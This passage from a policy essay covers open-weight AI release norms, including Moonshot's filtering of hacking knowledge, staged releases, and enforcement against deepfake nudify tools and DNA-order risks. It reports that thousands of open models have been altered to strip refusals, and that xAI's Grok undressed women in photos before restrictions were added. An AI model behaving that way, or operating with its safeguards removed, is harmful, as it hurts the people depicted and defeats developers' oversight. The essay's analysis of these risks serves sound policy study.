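So about five-sixths of the increase remained. One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro started from K3, so Moonshot could only affect what the model learned afterwards. Another is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, because the skills for attacking and defending software overlap so much. Biology was easier, because a model can be good at most tasks without knowing much about pathogens.

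Moonshot said that it did not want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what was already available, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not claim to have made the model harmless, and it argued that defenders need hacking abilities too, for example to check old code that nobody has reviewed for years. Both points are sensible, but DeepSeek's open model was better at hacking, and anyone could download it.

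### Refusals, filters and the owner's wishes

Banknote detection has probably lasted on people's own copiers because few owners want to defeat it and one owner's success does little to help the others. Neither is true of trained refusals. Many people want a model that never refuses, often for harmless reasons, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models altered specifically to disable the safeguards. Once somebody posts an altered copy, other people can use it without any skill. Copy protection on music failed for the same reason.

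Filtering does better on the first condition, at least in biology, because hardly anyone misses detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. It does no better on the second, since everyone can use a single restored copy. Its advantage over copy protection is that the file contains nothing to unlock, so an attacker has to find the missing knowledge and put it back.

Filtering therefore protects best against knowledge that is hard to find. If the material is easy to find, an attacker can easily put it back into the model, although a model that only repeats public information also adds less danger. Hacking knowledge is not hard to find, because thousands of security professionals have good reasons to want the ability.

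### Staged release since GPT-2

Moonshot chose to make its model slightly worse at something its customers might have wanted, which suggests that developers feel some pressure to be careful. Developers have held back models over fears of misuse since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but at first published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

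The delay was already becoming pointless by then. In August, two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Many researchers had also mocked OpenAI for exaggerating the danger.

Staged release has survived, though the stages can be much shorter. GPT-2's staged release took nine months. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. Twelve days may be long enough to notice an obvious problem, but it gives defenders little time to respond.

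Outsiders can still learn something about a model in a short gap between its announcement and the release of its weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and published the weights later (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). On 23 July, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). They found the model well behind the leading American ones (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*), but the British testers warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates a lasting risk of misuse.

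A test of an open-weight model also has to account for how other people will modify it. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copies were still weaker than o3, a closed model it had already released, so OpenAI released the weights. This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, but it depends on the company's own staff trying as hard as a determined attacker would.

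Some Chinese developers now endorse similar practices. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai jointly produced the framework by Tse and colleagues. It recommends testing the worst version of a model that a capable attacker could make, and sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, should release a yellow one in stages or limit who gets access, and should suspend the release of a red one. Z.ai released its own GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then to other users through its servers, and finally as published weights.

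The framework is voluntary and does not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. But it comes from a company with a commercial interest in publishing open weights, and it shows that caution about them is not limited to the United States.

### Promises under competition

The broadest set of promises dates from May 2024, when 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to decide which risks would be intolerable, to publish a plan for avoiding them, and not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below its limits. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was among the first signatories, but DeepSeek and Moonshot were not. The companies set their own limits, and the agreement had no penalties.

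Anthropic had made a stronger promise in 2023, to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The developer that stopped would also, it argued, lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic committed instead to publishing safety goals and regular reports on risk.

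The argument is plausible, but every competitor can make it. Ostrom's groups avoided this problem because their members watched one another, so each could hold back knowing that the others were doing the same. Anthropic's promise applied to Anthropic whatever anyone else did. That made the promise admirable but fragile, and the company gave it up when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company.

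The most popular rule for open weights is easier to keep under competition. Before release, a developer compares its model with what people can already get and asks how much danger it would add. Moonshot's principle of staying behind the closed models is a version of this rule. The rule restrains developers from going first, but it doesn't limit how dangerous their models can eventually become, because the baseline rises with each release. Closed companies release a stronger model, an open developer follows a few months later, and the next developer compares its own model with both. Every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

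### Openness as a norm

Many programmers think developers should publish their models' weights, so a developer that withholds them breaks a norm. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) traces this view to two older movements. The free software movement, which set up its foundation in 1985, holds that people should control their own computing and be free to run, study, change and share programs. The open-source movement of 1998 made the more practical argument that openness produces better software. Its official definition does not let licences exclude any field of use, so a licence that forbids building weapons does not count as open source.

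Supporters also defend open models on safety grounds. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and outsiders can use them to check what a developer says about its model. Nearly all the research on tampering relied on open weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could continue it. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines without sending secret code to another company. Lambert, who builds open models, thinks AI needs more openness for both safety and innovation.

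Another argument for open models is that they may be the only advanced AI that many governments can run and adapt themselves. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Restricting open models could also push people towards services that nobody supervises. The paper adds that researchers have removed safeguards from closed models too, through the services that let customers retrain them. But the developer of a closed model can monitor such a service and shut it down.

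These are good reasons to publish most models. They are weaker for the few that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because giving trusted groups access first would keep most of the benefits to research and defence. The arguments still affect the norm of caution, because it depends largely on reputation. As OpenAI learned in 2019, a developer that publishes a powerful model is likely to win more admirers than critics.

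### Ten companies

About ten companies could publish a leading open-weight model, though the exact number depends on how close to the leaders a model has to be. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models lists 18 releases since 2023 by eight developers, and all four from 2026 came from Z.ai and Moonshot. DeepSeek belongs with those two. Alibaba, MiniMax, Meta and Amazon have also published strong models, and Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could publish a leading model whenever they liked, but they don't publish their best ones. Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, would be an eleventh.

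Ten companies are few enough for a norm to work. They are easy to identify, and they will compete for the same customers for years. They can also see when one of them publishes a model, since anyone can download and test it. It is harder for them to check what a company did before the release. For example, nobody outside Moonshot has the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

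Punishment is the weakest part of the norms about releasing models. Ellickson's ranchers could sue a bad neighbour. An AI company that thinks a rival's release was reckless can complain or try to persuade hosting sites to remove the files, but it can't make customers stop using a good free model. In addition, most of the open developers are in China and most of the closed ones are in the United States, and each government wants its own companies to win.

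The prediction that norms hold among a few identifiable actors who deal with each other repeatedly is therefore only partly right here. Several companies have accepted the easy parts of the norm, such as testing a model, waiting a couple of weeks or giving up 9.5 points on a hacking test, but the hard part, which is to stop, has not held.

A norm against releasing dangerous models also fails if a single company breaks it. If nine of ten companies hold back a dangerous model and the tenth publishes a similar one, anyone can get it.

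## Hosts, payment firms and defenders once weights are public

Sexual images of real people are probably the clearest case so far of a harmful AI ability spreading through open-weight models. In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, and users soon trained it to depict particular people. They usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on file without changing the original weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this can take as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a powerful home computer has. The study found almost 35,000 such add-ons on public sites, with almost 15 million downloads. Some depicted celebrities, and others depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. In a sample of 2,000, 96 percent depicted women.

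Nobody can take published weights back from the people who have them, so governments and campaigners have put pressure on hosts and payment firms.

### Laws on images and tools

President Trump signed the main American law, the Take It Down Act, on 19 May 2025. Anyone who publishes an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, can go to prison for up to two years, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image, and any copies, within 48 hours of a request. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains where victims can complain if a platform misses the deadline.

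This is easier for the FTC than enforcing spam law, because the victim reports the image and a large platform can't hide. The agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. In June, American, French and Italian authorities seized two sites that hosted thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, according to the OECD's *US and International Authorities Seize Deepfake Porn Sites Targeting Famous Women* (2026).

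Other laws target "nudify" tools, which are websites and apps that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Britain made it a crime to supply them in April 2026. An EU ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short a test, but many of these sites make themselves hard to trace, and the size of the fine matters little if nobody can find the company.

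Minnesota also banned the tools, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law on free-speech grounds. The technology writer Mike Masnick thinks people who use nudify apps deserve to be shunned, but he also thinks xAI has a good case because the law is so broad.

### Civitai and the card companies

Most of the add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues found were on Civitai, a site where people share image models. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and made models of real people harder to find and to earn money from. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site still lost its card processor from 23 May. The same month, Civitai banned models of real people altogether, citing new laws as well as the payment companies. A rival site, Tensor.Art, later restricted models of celebrities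 under similar pressure, though it called the change temporary.

Within weeks, the card companies got Civitai to make changes that its own rules hadn't achieved in years. Those rules already prohibited sexual images of real people, yet *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 15 percent of 221,304 files on the site were add-ons designed to imitate a real person.

But Civitai's users had started saving the models before the ban. They uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban made many of the models harder to find, though it could not affect private copies.

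Nudify sites have been more resistant to payment pressure. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 of them and followed the payments on 28. Some show a card checkout but convert the money into cryptocurrency, so the card companies have trouble seeing what the payments are for. Others accept Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's and Google's app stores and spend inside the messaging app Telegram. One site recruits people to take payments through their personal accounts and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Unlike the spammers who relied on three banks, nudify sites have no obvious payment bottleneck.

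Nudifier sites do share other suppliers. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 sites and found that 62 apparently used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and that 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Losing these suppliers would at least inconvenience the sites.

App stores have had more success. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could remove clothes from pictures of women. Both companies deleted many of them, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found others in March. When it repeated its searches in June, it found none. General photo editors that can do this are harder to catch because they don't advertise it.

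### Did the number of images fall?

The best study of the Take It Down Act's early effect is discouraging. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for fake pornography, closed. Its operators said an unnamed "critical service provider" had dropped them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other forums, two of which they do not name.

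For the deepfake section of each forum, they built a comparison from its other pornography sections, weighted so that the mix had followed the same path before the two events. If the law and the closure had frightened people, the deepfake sections should have fallen below the comparison. All three rose above it:

| Forum section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
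| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, since users are anonymous |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |

In a sample of opening posts on 4chan, 86 percent were requests for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved the activity elsewhere. Their data are better evidence that it didn't fall than that it moved. AI image tools were improving throughout the year, which would have increased posts in the deepfake sections but not in the others. The rise on Website A also began in March, before either event. The data stop in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours, so the study can't show whether that duty works.

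Traffic to nudify sites didn't fall either. Ten leading sites received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated that the 181 sites it studied averaged 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Their operators keep finding ways to advertise. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research firm Graphika, describes Facebook adverts that led to harmless-looking addresses, and a network of about 45,000 probably fake X accounts that promoted one service.

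A little evidence points the other way. A researcher writing for EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, searched two dozen deepfake sites for the names of legislators. Legislators from countries with explicit laws against this abuse appeared less often. This is an early result, and countries with such laws may differ in other ways.

The clearest success involved a model that its developer could still restrict, which nobody could do with Stable Diffusion once its weights were public. Around the start of 2026, users of X publicly asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos. After an outcry, xAI restricted image editing to paying users on 9 January and added further safeguards five days later. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Grok then seemed to stop complying, even though people posted another 33,000 requests in February.

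The 40 million visitors also show that many people who could run an open model at home prefer a website, like the 1990s computer users who took whatever encryption came with their browser. Pressure on companies can hinder website users, but it hardly affects the people on 4chan who follow guides to making the images on their own machines.

### What a user of a dangerous model still needs

Someone who wants to misuse a large language model may need more help than someone making fake nudes. Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, the weights of Kimi K3 take up

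2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a user would need three servers. Buying them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Renting all 24 chips at $4 an hour each would cost $96 an hour, or about $4,600 for a weekend.

A cloud company could therefore ask who the customer is, as a bank does when someone opens an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with hacking. A customer who only ran a downloaded model would have had to prove their identity but would not have triggered a report. The November 2026 chip rule also gives data centres a reason to investigate their customers, but twenty-four H100s have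 only about 3 percent of the processing power at which it applies.

Identity checks by cloud companies would deter some people and help police afterwards. The companies still would not know what a customer was doing, since they generally promise not to look inside rented servers. Many people instead pay a company to run an open model for them, and that company can read and filter their requests, just as Anthropic can. A careful criminal would avoid such companies, use a stolen identity, or choose a smaller model that runs on a few second-hand chips.

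Model-hosting sites are weaker chokepoints. Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model to keep it from casual users, but anyone who has downloaded it can upload it elsewhere. People can also share weights through BitTorrent, which the French company Mistral used to release a model in 2023.

Biological weapons offer a better chokepoint, because a model can't supply the materials. Many companies make DNA to order, and a person trying to build a virus might need to buy some. In DNA synthesis screening, the seller compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, has an expert examine any match, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Many of the largest sellers screen orders voluntarily.

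Two tests suggest that screening of DNA orders needs improvement. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the DNA. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and the screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work, but it still missed some dangerous ones.

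American rules have moved slowly. A 2024 framework would have required researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from sellers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The government's AI Action Plan that July called for a similar requirement with better enforcement. A funding condition doesn't bind a company that sells only to private customers, and a buyer turned away by one seller can try another that doesn't screen. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. A rule that covers only mail-order companies would still miss the short pieces of DNA that some laboratories can make on their own machines.

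### Does enforcement move to the remaining intermediaries?

The third prediction from the earlier cases was that enforcement would shift to intermediaries, and the case of fake sexual images strongly supports it. Nearly every measure described here was aimed at a platform, payment company, app store or website operator. Civitai and the app stores gave in to this pressure, but nobody has shown that people make fewer images as a result.

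How well this kind of control works seems to depend on what a person needs besides the model. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs an audience, so removing the image from popular platforms limits the harm even if it remains on the maker's computer. A would-be bioterrorist needs DNA and laboratory equipment. Hacking is the hardest of the three to control this way because the attacker may need only a computer, an internet connection and a victim with flawed software, so the obvious remedy is to fix the flaw before an attacker exploits it.

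### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former OpenAI board member, makes the general case for preparation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Like Heim and Pilz, Toner expects a leading company to reach a dangerous capability first and many others to follow as costs fall. To prevent that spread indefinitely, governments would have to control more and more people and ordinary computers, which would be intrusive and would probably fail. Toner therefore wants governments to prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the period before the capability becomes widespread.

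*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what preparing could involve. It starts from a similar premise, that controlling which models exist and who has them gets harder as more developers can build them, and that such control also blocks good uses. The paper says society can make harmful use less likely, stop that use from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. With fake nudes, all three are possible without control over the model: a criminal penalty discourages someone from making the image, a platform's filter stops an upload, and the 48-hour rule limits how far the image spreads.

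Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that nobody knows how dangerous AI will be, so governments should prefer policies that help in many possible futures. Restricting AI to a few companies, they argue, would need strict enforcement around the world and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security. They also doubt that safeguards in a model can do much, because the model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. An email asking an employee to open an attachment may be routine or an attack, and the words can be identical. The company receiving it can check who sent it and what the attachment does, so it is better placed to stop an attack. They add that defenders can use AI too, and that programmers have long used automated tools to find bugs before attackers do.

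Their argument depends partly on their view that society adopts AI slowly, because organisations need years to change how they work. Slow adoption is reassuring about some dangers but could make this one worse, because a hospital may need months of testing and approval before it changes its software, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out.

### Software security in 2026

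Software security is the first big test of these ideas. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and software maintainers an early version of Claude Mythos so they could find and fix flaws before others had a model equally good at hacking.

If the British estimate is right that open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking, one as good as the April version of Mythos would appear between August and November. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November and ranked it behind closed models that were at least three months old. That is roughly consistent with the estimate, though Moonshot's own test can't show exactly when an open model caught up with Mythos.

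Whether seven months is enough depends on how long it takes to repair software. Someone has to find the flaw, convince the maintainer that it is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get customers to install it. Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw. If finding the flaw takes one month, fixing it takes the full 90 days, and installing the fix takes another two months, the process takes about six months. That is just fast enough if open models catch up in seven months, but too slow if they catch up in four.

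The final step often takes longer than that. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017. Two months later, WannaCry still infected hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals, because their owners hadn't installed the update. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

So far, AI has sped up the search much more than the repairs. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That means only

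217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4 percent

had been marked fixed. The true share may be higher, since a list like this can lag behind the repairs, and some of the flaws may be minor or hard to exploit. VulnCheck was also a critic of the project. But many maintainers are volunteers, and thousands of accurate bug reports are still thousands of jobs for them.

Toner's premises hold up fairly well here. A leading company reached the capability first, others followed within months, and defenders got some time. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that AI would help defenders find bugs. The preparation went wrong because the project increased the number of bug reports much faster than the number of people to deal with them. Money for maintainers, AI tools that write and test fixes, and automatic updates would make the same few months more useful. Without them, somebody else may later use an open model to find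 the flaws left unrepaired.

### Harms that allow no second try

Supporters of non-proliferation, which aims to keep a capability from spreading at all, reply that adaptation suits harms that society can survive and learn from. Spam filters improved because people received billions of spam messages. A pandemic could kill millions before anybody learned how to respond. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare advanced AI to the materials for weapons of mass destruction and want governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting weights from theft and building in safeguards.

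Defence can also cost far more than attack. Canadian researchers announced in 2017 that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. They were highly skilled and had a proper laboratory, so this would be harder for most people than the price suggests. Still, protecting a country against an unknown virus costs billions, because it requires surveillance, vaccines, masks and better ventilation for everyone. In 2020, Britain approved a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but about 1.5 million people worldwide had already died.

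This reply is strong for biology but weaker for most hacking, where companies can usually restore their systems and fix the flaw. But it doesn't make non-proliferation easier. If a dangerous biology model is small and cheap to train, chip controls won't stop it, and governments will need DNA screening and vaccines whether or not they restrict weights.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Toner's buffer exists only while the capability is hard to get, and restricting chips and keeping weights secret can make it last longer. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic had not published the weights of Mythos.
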